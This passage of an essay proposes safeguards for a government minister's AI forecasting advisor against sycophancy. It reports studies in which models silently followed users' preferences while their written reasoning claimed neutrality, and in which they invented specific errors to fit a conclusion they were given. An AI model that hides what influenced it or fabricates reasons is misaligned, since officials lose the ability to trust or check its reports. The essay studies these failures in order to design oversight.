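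People who wrote first for a reader whose views they didn't know couldn't conform to those views, and they became more self-critical. Their thoughts were the most complex in the experiment, apparently because they were preparing for objections from either side.

People who had already marked an opinion became defensive if they expected to justify it. Their thoughts were simpler and more one-sided than those of people who had marked an opinion confidentially. Stating an opinion had no such effect on people who didn't expect to justify it, so the defensiveness came from the two together.

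These results suggest three predictions for an AI advisor, if it behaves like the people in the experiment:

- An advisor that hears "70%" along with the question will drift towards 70%, and its reasons will drift with it.
- An advisor that has to explain its estimate before the reveal, to a reader whose view it doesn't know, will examine the evidence most critically. The office should therefore ask for reasons with the recorded estimate as well as after the reveal.
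- An advisor that has recorded 30% and then has to justify itself to the minister will mostly look for arguments in favour of 30%.

The usual wording of the last step could make this defensiveness worse. If only a change needs reasons, keeping the 30% takes no effort. Asking for reasons whether or not the estimate changes would remove that advantage, though the reasons could still be one-sided.

The table supports the commit-first procedure less than it appears to. People who marked their opinions first barely moved towards their audience, but they already knew the audience's views when they did so. Tetlock and colleagues were surprised that this group didn't conform, and concluded that people had moved only when they had time to think through the other person's point of view. Nobody in the experiment stated an opinion, learned the audience's view and then had a chance to revise. The issues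 also had no correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether more complex thoughts led to better judgments.

Models may also respond to different pressures than people do. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock described "elastic-band shifts", in which people move toward their audience's view and return to their own once the audience has gone. The models that Shapira and colleagues tested showed little sign of such shifts, since they deferred to a user about equally whether or not the user would see the answer. The prediction of defensiveness is more plausible for models, because the own-answer effect could produce it without an audience.

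### Whether the stated reasons reveal the cause

Written reasons can constrain a revision only if they have some connection to what caused it. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues...* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested this connection in 15 open models. It examined the reasoning that models write before answering, which people often treat as a record of how a model reached its conclusion.

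The models answered questions on subjects such as politics and ethics, and were also given material about the user's preferences. This material appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, such as a lookup of the user's emails. It was either a summary of the preference or raw data, such as old messages and browsing history, from which the model had to infer it. One AI judge read only the answer and decided whether it followed the preference. Another read only the reasoning and decided whether it stated a decision to follow the preference.

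The researchers counted only answers that took a stance on questions where the same model had made no firm commitment without the preference. Between 43% and 58% of these answers followed the user's preference, depending on how it was delivered. The reasoning often omitted this, and the omissions depended heavily on where the preference had appeared. For the small Qwen 3.5-9B, the table shows how often the reasoning behind an answer that followed the preference recorded the decision to follow it:

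| Where the preference appeared | Summarised | Implied by raw material |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's message | 90% to 97% | 83% to 94% |
| In a user profile returned by a tool | 87% | 68% |
| In emails returned by a tool | 26% | 10% |

In all 15 models, silent adoption (an answer that followed the preference without any record of the decision) was 3 to 21 percentage points more common when the preference came from a tool. It was also more common for implied preferences in 28 of 30 comparisons. Even in DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, about a quarter of all the counted answers silently followed a preference that the model had inferred from a tool's raw results.

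In one example, a user asked what to say at a county meeting about resettling Afghan refugees. A tool returned old messages in which the user sympathised with refugees. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B planned "balanced" talking points in its reasoning, then wrote a one-sided case for accepting the refugees. When the old messages were unsympathetic to them, it again planned to be neutral but wrote a case against accepting them. An official who read only the reasoning would have thought both answers were impartial.

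Gema and colleagues also tried something close to a demand for written reasons, telling the models to attribute all relevant information to its source and explain how each source shaped the answer. This narrowed the gap in silent adoption between preferences from tools and preferences from users in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models silently adopted preferences in the user's own message more often. Telling the models that a monitoring system would review their reasoning didn't reliably help either.

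With more reasoning, some models disclosed more often that they were following a stated preference. When the user's message stated the preference, GPT-OSS-120B recorded its decision to follow it in 15% of cases at its lowest reasoning setting and 82% at its highest. But it followed the preference about as often at every setting. Some of the increase in disclosure may be an artefact, because longer reasoning gives the judge more places to find a disclosure.

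The exact rates depend on the judge, and a second AI judge found more disclosure in every model. The experiment also examined reasoning written before an answer, while a minister's file would contain an explanation written for others to read. Even so, the results suggest that asking for sources and reasons may not be enough to expose the minister's influence.

The minister's influence is easier to detect when a message openly reveals the minister's view. The danger is greater if the evidence folder contains the minister's emails or a speech predicting failure. These could influence the advisor before it records its 30% estimate, and its written reasons might not mention them. Somebody needs to remove such material before the advisor sees the folder.

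### Asking whether the answer would have been different

A more direct approach is to ask the model whether the user's opinion changed its answer. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* includes a test of this on Qwen3.6-27B, using personal disputes in which the model had to decide whether somebody was in the wrong.

To measure the opinion's true effect, the researchers first asked the model about each dispute in three neutral wordings, five times each, and kept only the disputes on which it gave a stable answer. They then asked five more times, presenting the opposite opinion as the user's own. They counted the opinion as having changed the answer if at least four of the five answers adopted the user's view, and as having made no difference if at least four kept the neutral answer. They dropped the remaining cases.

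They then showed the model one of its answers and asked, in effect, "Would your conclusion have been different if the user hadn't shared an opinion?" They scored the replies on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

| Who assessed the answer | Score |
|---|---|
| The same model, reading the conversation as an outsider | 0.608 |
| A larger outside model, GLM-5.3 | 0.697 |
| The model that gave the answer, asked directly | 0.754 |
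| A specially trained "observer" | 0.863 |

The model could partly detect when the opinion had changed its answer, and did better than a larger model that could read only the conversation. But a score of 0.754 means that, given one answer the opinion had changed and one it hadn't, the model would rate the unchanged one as more likely to have changed about a quarter of the time.

The observer was an extra role within the same model, separate from the assistant that talks to users. The researchers trained it to answer questions about the assistant's behaviour and checked its answers against what the assistant did. Two larger models with the same training, but without the assistant's weights, scored far lower. This suggests the observer used information inside the model that doesn't appear in the conversation. The study covered only one model, with its reasoning switched off, and used yes-or-no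 questions, so it doesn't show whether an observer could explain why a forecast moved by 16 points.

The commit-first procedure removes much of this guesswork. The advisor recorded its 30% estimate before seeing the minister's opinion, so nobody has to ask it to imagine what it would have said without having seen that opinion. The office still needs to find out how much of the later change came from the opinion and how much from answering a second time.

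### A control for being asked again

Models often change a judgment just because someone asks them to reconsider, as GPT-4o did in Kumaran's experiment. A study of revision therefore needs a control like RAND's. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) includes such a control in its test of eight models, which looked for errors in worked solutions to physics problems.

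After a model gave its verdict, the researchers showed it that verdict again with the correct final answer to the problem, and invited it to keep or revise its judgment. In the control, they sent the same invitation without the answer. The difference between the two conditions measures the effect of seeing the answer.

When a model had wrongly reported an error in a sound solution, seeing the correct answer made it withdraw the report 41 percentage points more often than a plain second look, the control, did. When a model had rightly reported an error in a solution that still reached the correct answer, seeing that answer made it withdraw the report 19 points more often than the control did. The 19-point figure is imprecise because there were only 24 such solutions. Without the control, the researchers would have attributed withdrawals to the answer that a second look alone would have caused.

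Control copies of the minister's advisor, which reconsider without seeing the minister's view, also show how much weight the advisor gave that view. Suppose the copies that see the view average 46% and the control copies average 36%. The view then accounts for a move in odds from 0.56 to 0.85, a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. Without the control copies, the whole move from 30% to 46% would have been attributed to the view, giving a ratio of about 2.

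The correction can also go the other way. If the control copies had fallen to 25%, the same 46% would imply a ratio of about 2.6, and the minister would need a better forecasting record to justify that ratio. The control can expose false explanations too. If the control copies also averaged 46%, the minister's view probably had little effect, and an advisor that cited it as the reason for the change would be wrong.

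### Reasons made to fit a conclusion

Another experiment by Yeadon and colleagues shows how readily a model can find reasons for a conclusion it has been given. They gave seven models sound physics solutions with a wrong final answer, which they told the models was known to be correct. The models reported errors in the solutions 58 percentage points more often than when they were given the true answer. Of the 199 new reports, 165 identified a particular step in the working as wrong, although the researchers' review had found no error in these solutions.

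Models could also overlook real errors when told that a wrong answer was correct. In 177 cases, a model had located the first mistake in a faulty solution without seeing any answer. When the researchers presented the solution's wrong conclusion as the known correct answer, the models accepted the solution in 98 of those cases, compared with only two when they saw the true answer. Strong models were vulnerable as well. Anthropic's Fable 5 reported errors in 83% of the faulty solutions when it saw no answer, but in only 19% when told that the wrong conclusion was right.

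The models' behavior was partly justified, because an answer known to be correct deserves a lot of weight. A minister's opinion may be wrong, so it would probably have a weaker effect. But the experiment shows that even a detailed reason that names a specific fault can be invented to fit the conclusion. Anyone who uses a second model to review the advisor's reasons should therefore not tell it which estimate the minister prefers.

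### Keeping the original evidence in view

Written reasons can also do harm if they replace the material they came from. Singh (2026), in *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 choose the better of two answers in 1,500 comparisons, using four methods. In one of these, the "evidence lock", the model read both answers and wrote down the relevant evidence without picking a winner. A fresh call to the model then chose from that record, without access to the question or the answers. The table shows how often each method agreed with human preferences.

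| How the model decided | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Read both answers and chose | 75.3% | 75.8% |
| Listed the evidence and chose, with both answers in view | 76.0% | 75.6% |
| Chose from a saved record of the evidence | 71.7% | 70.0% |
| Chose from two saved records, one written about each answer separately | 67.3% | 69.2% |

Listing the evidence did no harm while the model could still see the answers. When the models had to choose from the saved record alone, scores fell by 4.3 points for Claude and 5.6 for GPT-5, compared with listing the evidence and choosing with the answers in view. The choices also became less stable. When Singh swapped the order of the two answers, Claude changed its choice in 18.9% of comparisons with the evidence lock and 10.9% with the ordinary method, while GPT-5 did so in 15.9% and 8.3%.

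The loss probably occurred because the summaries left out details that the models couldn't recover without seeing the original. The experiment can't confirm this, because the evidence lock also added an extra call and separated the reading from the decision. Human preferences also aren't the same as correct answers, and both models are now more than a year old. But the loss appeared for both models and in all three datasets that supplied the comparisons.

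The commit-first procedure should therefore freeze the estimate and its reasons, but still give the advisor the briefing when it reconsiders. Suppose the advisor recorded "30%, because both sides have made concessions since March", and the minister then mentions a dispute over fishing quotas. If the advisor sees only that record, it can't tell whether the dispute is new information or was already in the briefing. It needs the briefing to avoid counting the same evidence twice. The control copies and anyone who checks the reasons later need it too.

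### Two explanations for the same change

Suppose the advisor has moved from 30% to 46%, and the file contains this explanation:

> The other side withdrew its offer on fishing quotas this morning, according to a notice on its trade ministry's website. I assumed in my first estimate that the offer stood. I think a withdrawal like this is about twice as likely before talks that fail as before talks that succeed, so I have doubled the odds of failure.

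Now suppose it contains this one instead:

> The minister has followed these talks closely and believes they are more likely to fail than succeed. On reflection, I gave too little weight to the political obstacles, and 46% is a better estimate.

Both explanations support the same number and may sound equally thoughtful, but an official can check the one about fishing quotas. The official can find out whether the notice exists and use the original briefing to see whether the advisor already knew about the withdrawal. The weakest part of the explanation is the claim that a withdrawal is twice as likely before a failure. The official could ask which past negotiations support that claim, and what the estimate would be if the ratio were only 1.5 (about 39%).

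The explanation about the minister gives an official almost nothing to check. It leaves out what the obstacles are and why they matter more than they did an hour earlier, and "on reflection" could just as well describe any change in either direction, including a move to 60%.

The minister's view can still be a good reason for the change. If the minister's past forecasts justify a likelihood ratio of 2, 46% is the right answer even without any news from the talks. A better explanation would be: "The minister's opinion is the only new information. The minister's record on similar talks supports a ratio of about 2." An official could then check that claim against the record and ask whether the minister had relied on the same briefing as the advisor.

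Even the explanation about fishing quotas might be a rationalization for a change that the minister's opinion caused. The office can test this by giving a fresh copy of the advisor the briefing and the notice, but not the minister's view. If the copy's estimate is close to 46%, the notice is enough to support the change. If it is 33%, the notice explains only a small part of the change, and something else probably influenced the advisor.

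A result near 46% wouldn't prove that the notice changed the advisor's mind. The advisor might have followed the minister and then found a good reason for doing so. The difference hardly matters for this forecast, because the evidence supports 46% either way. It matters more for how far the office should trust the advisor next time, when the minister may have an equally firm opinion and no news to support it.

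## A worked design for a political leader's AI advisor

On 21 October 2026, South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, posted on X under the heading "I asked Gemini". Critics had objected to the head of a new investigative agency attending a Cabinet meeting, and Lee shared an answer from Google's chatbot that supported his legal position. *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (Yi, 2026) describes how opposition politicians then published Gemini answers that suited them. One politician had asked whether the attendance could undermine confidence in the investigators' neutrality, and Gemini's answer was that it could.

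Those answers are compatible, since a practice can be legal and still damage trust. Each side got the answer it wanted by choosing its question. Lee had wanted agency heads at Cabinet meetings since January, and he said he already knew the answer and cited Gemini to show that his critics were wrong. He therefore formed his view before Gemini answered, and his post can't show how Gemini would have answered a neutral question.

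Other leaders have revealed less. Donald Trump told reporters in September that he uses AI, but when they asked how, he replied, "I don't want to tell you that" (Han, 2026, *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling*). Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told a newspaper in 2025 that he uses AI tools (Il Blog di Beppe Grillo, 2025, *Quando il politico consulta ChatGPT, il caso del primo ministro svedese*).

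No published trial seems to have tested the commit-first procedure with ministers or officials. The nearest experiment is a game in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), in which online participants playing city managers made a forecast, could get advice from an AI or a human expert, and then made a final forecast. In that game the participant commits first, rather than the advisor. A design for a minister's office therefore has to combine parts that researchers have mostly tested separately.

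### Writing the question

"How likely are the talks to fail?" is too vague to score, because talks can stall for months while both governments call it a pause. Staff could write this instead:

> What is the probability that the two governments will not have signed a trade agreement by 30 June 2027? Count an agreement as signed only if both governments have published the signed text.

The date matters as much as the test. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026), a study of AI forecasts about an ongoing conflict, notes that a shorter or longer window could change how some events are scored. The forecast may also change the outcome. A minister who believes a forecast that the talks have a 70% chance of failing might improve the government's offer and save them, which would make a sound forecast look wrong. Staff can add "if the government keeps to its current offer" to the question, but then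 they can score it only if the government keeps to that offer.

The request also has to be a real question. The best evidence for this is the "Ask Don't Tell" study from the UK AI Security Institute. Dubois and colleagues began with 40 yes-or-no questions on which reasonable people disagree, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. They rewrote each question as a plain claim, a belief and a conviction. They attributed the belief and the conviction either to "I" or to "the user", and wrote a positive and a negative version of everything, which made ten statements per question. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each of the 440 questions and statements ten times. Two AI graders then scored every reply from 0 to 3 on five signs of sycophancy, such as flattery and avoiding disagreement, for a maximum of 15.

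The researchers found a gap of 24 percentage points between questions and statements, although the median score was only 1 out of 15. Attributing a belief to "the user" instead of "I" helped only a little, so an official would not solve the problem by writing "the minister believes the talks will fail".

They also compared ways of handling a statement a user has already made. The numbers below come from their statistical model and have no everyday unit. Lower numbers mean less sycophancy.

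| What happened to the user's statement | Estimated sycophancy |
|---|---|
| The model answered it directly | 1.13 |
| The model had an instruction not to be sycophantic | 0.51 |
| The model reworded it as a question, then answered | 0.16 |
| A separate model reworded it, and the answering model saw only the question | −0.55 |

The study measured the tone of single replies to questions with no right answer, so it can't show how much a statement would shift a probability estimate. But neutral wording takes little effort, and a separate model can reword the request if the minister insists on dictating it.

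A question can still be leading, as the Korean politicians showed. One check is to ask the opposite question in a separate conversation. If the advisor puts the chance of no agreement at 30% and the chance of an agreement at 58%, the answers add up to 88% instead of 100%, so at least one is unreliable. An official who disagrees with the minister should also approve the wording.

### Keeping the minister's view out

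When the advisor receives evidence about the trade talks, the minister's view can come with it, for example through an assistant's memory of past chats. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real chatbot use from 38 American students, who averaged 90 queries each. When models also received a memory profile drawn from those chats, overly agreeable personal advice increased by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% for Claude Sonnet 4, with no significant change for GPT-5.1. Models could sometimes work out political views too. Participants judged that GPT-4.1 Mini understood theirs at least fairly well in 71% of cases. An assistant might therefore have a good idea of which answer a minister would welcome, even if the minister has never mentioned the trade talks to it.

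The advisor should start with an empty conversation and no memory. In tests of 14 models, *From Preference Data to Personalization* found that a profile of the user placed just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Long analytical text with no personal content slightly lowered it, but conversations belonging to a different person also raised it, so borrowing an aide's account doesn't solve the problem.

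A leader's public speeches are harder to handle. An advisor that searches for news of the talks will soon find the minister's speech predicting failure. Removing the speech may be a mistake, because the other side heard it and may react to it, so it is evidence about the talks as well as a clue to the minister's opinion. The office can run the question with and without the speech and store both results. It should also leave out which government is asking, since a model may know a prominent leader's positions from its training data.

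Briefing papers can indirectly convey the minister's view if officials have written what they think the minister wants to read. Slanted news can also bias the advisor's estimate. Lu and Zhang (2026) found in *The Corroboration Illusion* that it substantially shifted the forecasts of small open models that relied on search. Someone outside the minister's team should assemble the evidence and include the best case for each outcome.

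### Asking several times

The office asks the advisor the question in ten fresh conversations. Suppose the answers are 24%, 27%, 28%, 29%, 30%, 30%, 31%, 33%, 35% and 38%. The office records the median, 30%, as the estimate and stores all ten answers with it. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), the median of five forecasts generally gave better results than a single forecast.

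Some variation of this kind is normal. When Lu and Zhang ran a small open model twice on the same questions, its forecasts differed by 6 percentage points on average.

Adding models from other developers may not help much. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven models forecast 104 football matches, and their probabilities had an average correlation of 0.943. Averaging all seven improved on the typical model's Brier score by only 0.0047. Forecasts about politics may vary more, but an office shouldn't count two chatbots that agree as two independent opinions.

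A good format for the stored reasons comes from Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*. Their system starts from a base probability, lists the developments that the base leaves out, gives each one a likelihood ratio, and multiplies. For the trade talks, an entry might look like this:

- About 40% of comparable talks have failed, which is odds of 0.67.
- Both sides have made concessions since March, with a ratio of 0.5.
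- The other country has an election in May, with a ratio of 1.3.

The resulting odds are 0.67 × 0.5 × 1.3 = 0.43, a probability of about 30%. If the minister later objects that the concessions were empty, everyone can see which number that affects and recalculate. With GPT-5.4, this format improved the Brier score from 0.134 to 0.123 on one prediction market's questions and from 0.103 to 0.087 on another's, compared with an ordinary search-and-answer system. Many of those questions were about share prices or sport, where good base figures are easy to find. For trade talks, choosing "comparable" cases is itself a judgment, and an advisor could use it to reach almost any number.

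### Storing the estimate

The simplest way to store the estimate is in a log that timestamps each entry and doesn't let anyone edit or delete it. The log should belong to someone outside the minister's team, such as the civil servant who keeps Cabinet records. This is enough if everyone trusts that person not to alter the estimate or leak it to the minister early.

A cryptographic commitment needs less trust. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes such a commitment as "hiding", because it reveals nothing about the message, and "binding", because nobody can later open it to show a different message. The office can make one with a hash function, a program that turns any file into a short string of characters called a hash. The same file always produces the same hash, and even a tiny change to the file produces a completely different one. For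 a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash.

1. Software puts the question, the time, the ten answers and the reasons into a file.
2. It adds a long random string and calculates the hash of the whole file.
3. The office gives the hash to the minister and an auditor, and keeps the file secret.
4. At the reveal, the office opens the file. Anyone can calculate its hash again and check that it matches.

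The random string stops people from guessing the estimate before the reveal. If the software hashed only the estimate, a whole-number percentage from 0 to 100, an aide could hash all 101 possible values and see which one matched. A laptop would do this in well under a second. A random string of 32 bytes has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, or about 1 followed by 77 zeros, and the aide would have to guess that too. The string must stay secret until the reveal, because anyone who has it would again have only 101 values to try. The written reasons would also make the file harder to guess, but the random string protects it even if the reasons are predictable.

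*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) uses this method in a public forecasting contest for AI systems. Each system submits a hash computed from its forecasts and a 32-byte secret, reveals the forecasts and the secret after the deadline, and later receives a Brier score. The contest stores the hashes on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single organisation controls, but a minister's office could email its hashes to the auditor instead.

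A commitment proves that a file hasn't changed since the office made the hash, but not that the model wrote the file or that there was only one. A dishonest aide could commit to separate files estimating 10%, 30%, 50% and 70%, then open whichever was convenient. The auditor should therefore accept only one numbered commitment for each question and require the office to open every one. The office also needs to back up the files, because nobody can recover a lost file from its hash.

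### Opening both estimates

The minister writes down 70%, with reasons, before anyone opens the advisor's file. This number may already reflect an AI's opinion, since the minister or an aide may have asked a chatbot on a private phone. If that chatbot uses the same model as the advisor, the two estimates could agree for that reason alone. The form for recording the minister's estimate should therefore include a question about earlier chatbot use.

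The ten copies of the advisor then receive their own records, the original briefing, and the minister's number and reasons. Ten control copies receive everything except the minister's view. All of them explain why they have kept or changed their estimates. The brief could then include these figures, followed by the reasons:

| Entry | Estimate of failure |
|---|---|
| Advisor's recorded estimate | 30% (ten answers, from 24% to 38%) |
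| Minister's sealed estimate | 70% |
| Advisor's estimate after the reveal | 46% |
| Control copies, without the minister's view | 31% |
| Average of the recorded and sealed estimates | 50% |

The most likely failure at this point is that someone editing the brief shortens it to "AI estimate: 46%", and the minister's colleagues mistake the revised figure for an independent one. The recorded estimate therefore has to appear wherever the revised one does.

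Someone also has to check the facts behind the reasons. Bryson (2026), in *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, warns that even when a chatbot names its sources, there is no reason to believe its answer came from them. The leader's office can still look up the sources and see whether they support the answer, but it has to set aside time to do so.

### Scoring the forecasts

After 30 June 2027, an official outside the minister's team applies the test in the question and enters the Brier scores. One result shows very little about who forecasts better. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that it takes about 350 resolved forecasts to reliably detect an advantage of 0.02 over a market price. A similar calculation gives roughly 300 for a minister and an advisor whose average scores differ by 0.05 and whose estimates typically differ by 32 percentage points. Their gap in skill is larger, but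 luck also affects each result more because their estimates are further apart.

At one question a week, collecting 300 forecasts would take almost six years, which is longer than most ministers stay in a job. The office should also ask many smaller questions that resolve quickly, such as whether the next round of talks will start on time. A good record on those would be only indirect evidence of accuracy on the big questions.

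### Getting round the procedure

An aide who wants a higher number can keep running the question until one appears. The ten answers in the example have a standard deviation of about 4 points, so the highest of 20 answers will on average be about 8 points above the mean. That turns 30% into 38% without any change to the wording. Rewording the question could move it further.

Researchers have the same problem when they adjust an AI analysis until it gives the result they want. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose registering the full method in advance and then running it on the first suitable model released afterwards, so that nobody can adjust the method to suit the model. They tested this with 20 models and 11 set-ups on two tasks with known answers. When a set-up produced a false result on one model, it did not do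 so on the next in about 73% of cases.

A minister can't wait for a new model before each negotiation, but the office can set the question's wording and the number of runs in advance. It can also send every request through one system that logs it. An auditor can sometimes put the same question and briefing to a model the staff had no chance to try. A large difference between the answers would be a reason to inspect the log, though it wouldn't prove cheating.

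None of this stops an aide from trying the question on a private account and then deciding whether to ask it officially. The minister can also avoid unwelcome answers by never asking certain questions. A standing list of questions would help with both. If the office has to ask about the talks on the first Monday of every month, nobody can skip the question because the answer looks awkward.

### Speaking orders and intelligence rules

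Institutions have long used speaking orders to limit the influence of rank. The Mishnah, a Jewish legal text from around 200 CE, has judges in capital cases give their opinions starting from the side of the bench, where the junior judges sat. The usual explanation is that junior judges might not dare to contradict a senior judge who had already spoken. An AI advisor that answers before the minister is in a similar position, except that a junior judge may know the senior one well enough to guess his opinion.

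Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets rules for written analysis in American intelligence agencies, ties words to ranges of probability, so that "unlikely" means 20% to 45%, "roughly even chance" means 45% to 55%, and "likely" means 55% to 80%. The advisor's 30%, its revised 46% and the minister's 70% would each get a different term. The directive also requires analysts to explain how a new judgment compares with earlier ones, much like the last step of the commit-first procedure.

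The agencies' joint estimates can also include dissents. In October 2002 the State Department's intelligence bureau put on record that it did not find the evidence for a revived Iraqi nuclear weapons programme compelling. The bureau's doubts were justified, but the United States invaded five months later. A minister can also ignore an AI advisor's recorded estimate.

### Time, secrecy and political risk

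The model answers in minutes, but staff might need a few hours to write the question, remove the minister's views from the evidence and get a second official's approval. That is reasonable for a decision due next week, but too slow for a crisis call at night.

Confidentiality could be a bigger problem. A briefing on trade talks may include the worst deal the government would accept, which would help the other side if it leaked. The office therefore needs a system that the government controls, not an ordinary commercial chatbot, even if the best models aren't available there. The procedure also means more people see the papers, including the official who assembles the evidence and the auditor who opens the file.

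The political risk may put ministers off. In November 2026, after a newspaper published photographs, Downing Street had to explain that an aide had asked ChatGPT for feedback on a draft speech, and said that nobody had used the suggestions (EconoTimes, *Downing Street Says Aide Sought ChatGPT Feedback on Speech Draft*). A file showing that the minister broke off the talks on a hunch that the risk was 70%, when an AI had estimated 30%, would be a much bigger story.

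A release rule agreed in advance could limit this risk. The office could publish only the hash at first, then open the file to a parliamentary committee once the question has resolved. Secrecy until then would let the minister disagree with the advisor without a public argument, and the hash would reveal any change to the estimate. But a minister who still expects the file to cause embarrassment can ask a chatbot on a private phone instead, leaving the office with no record.
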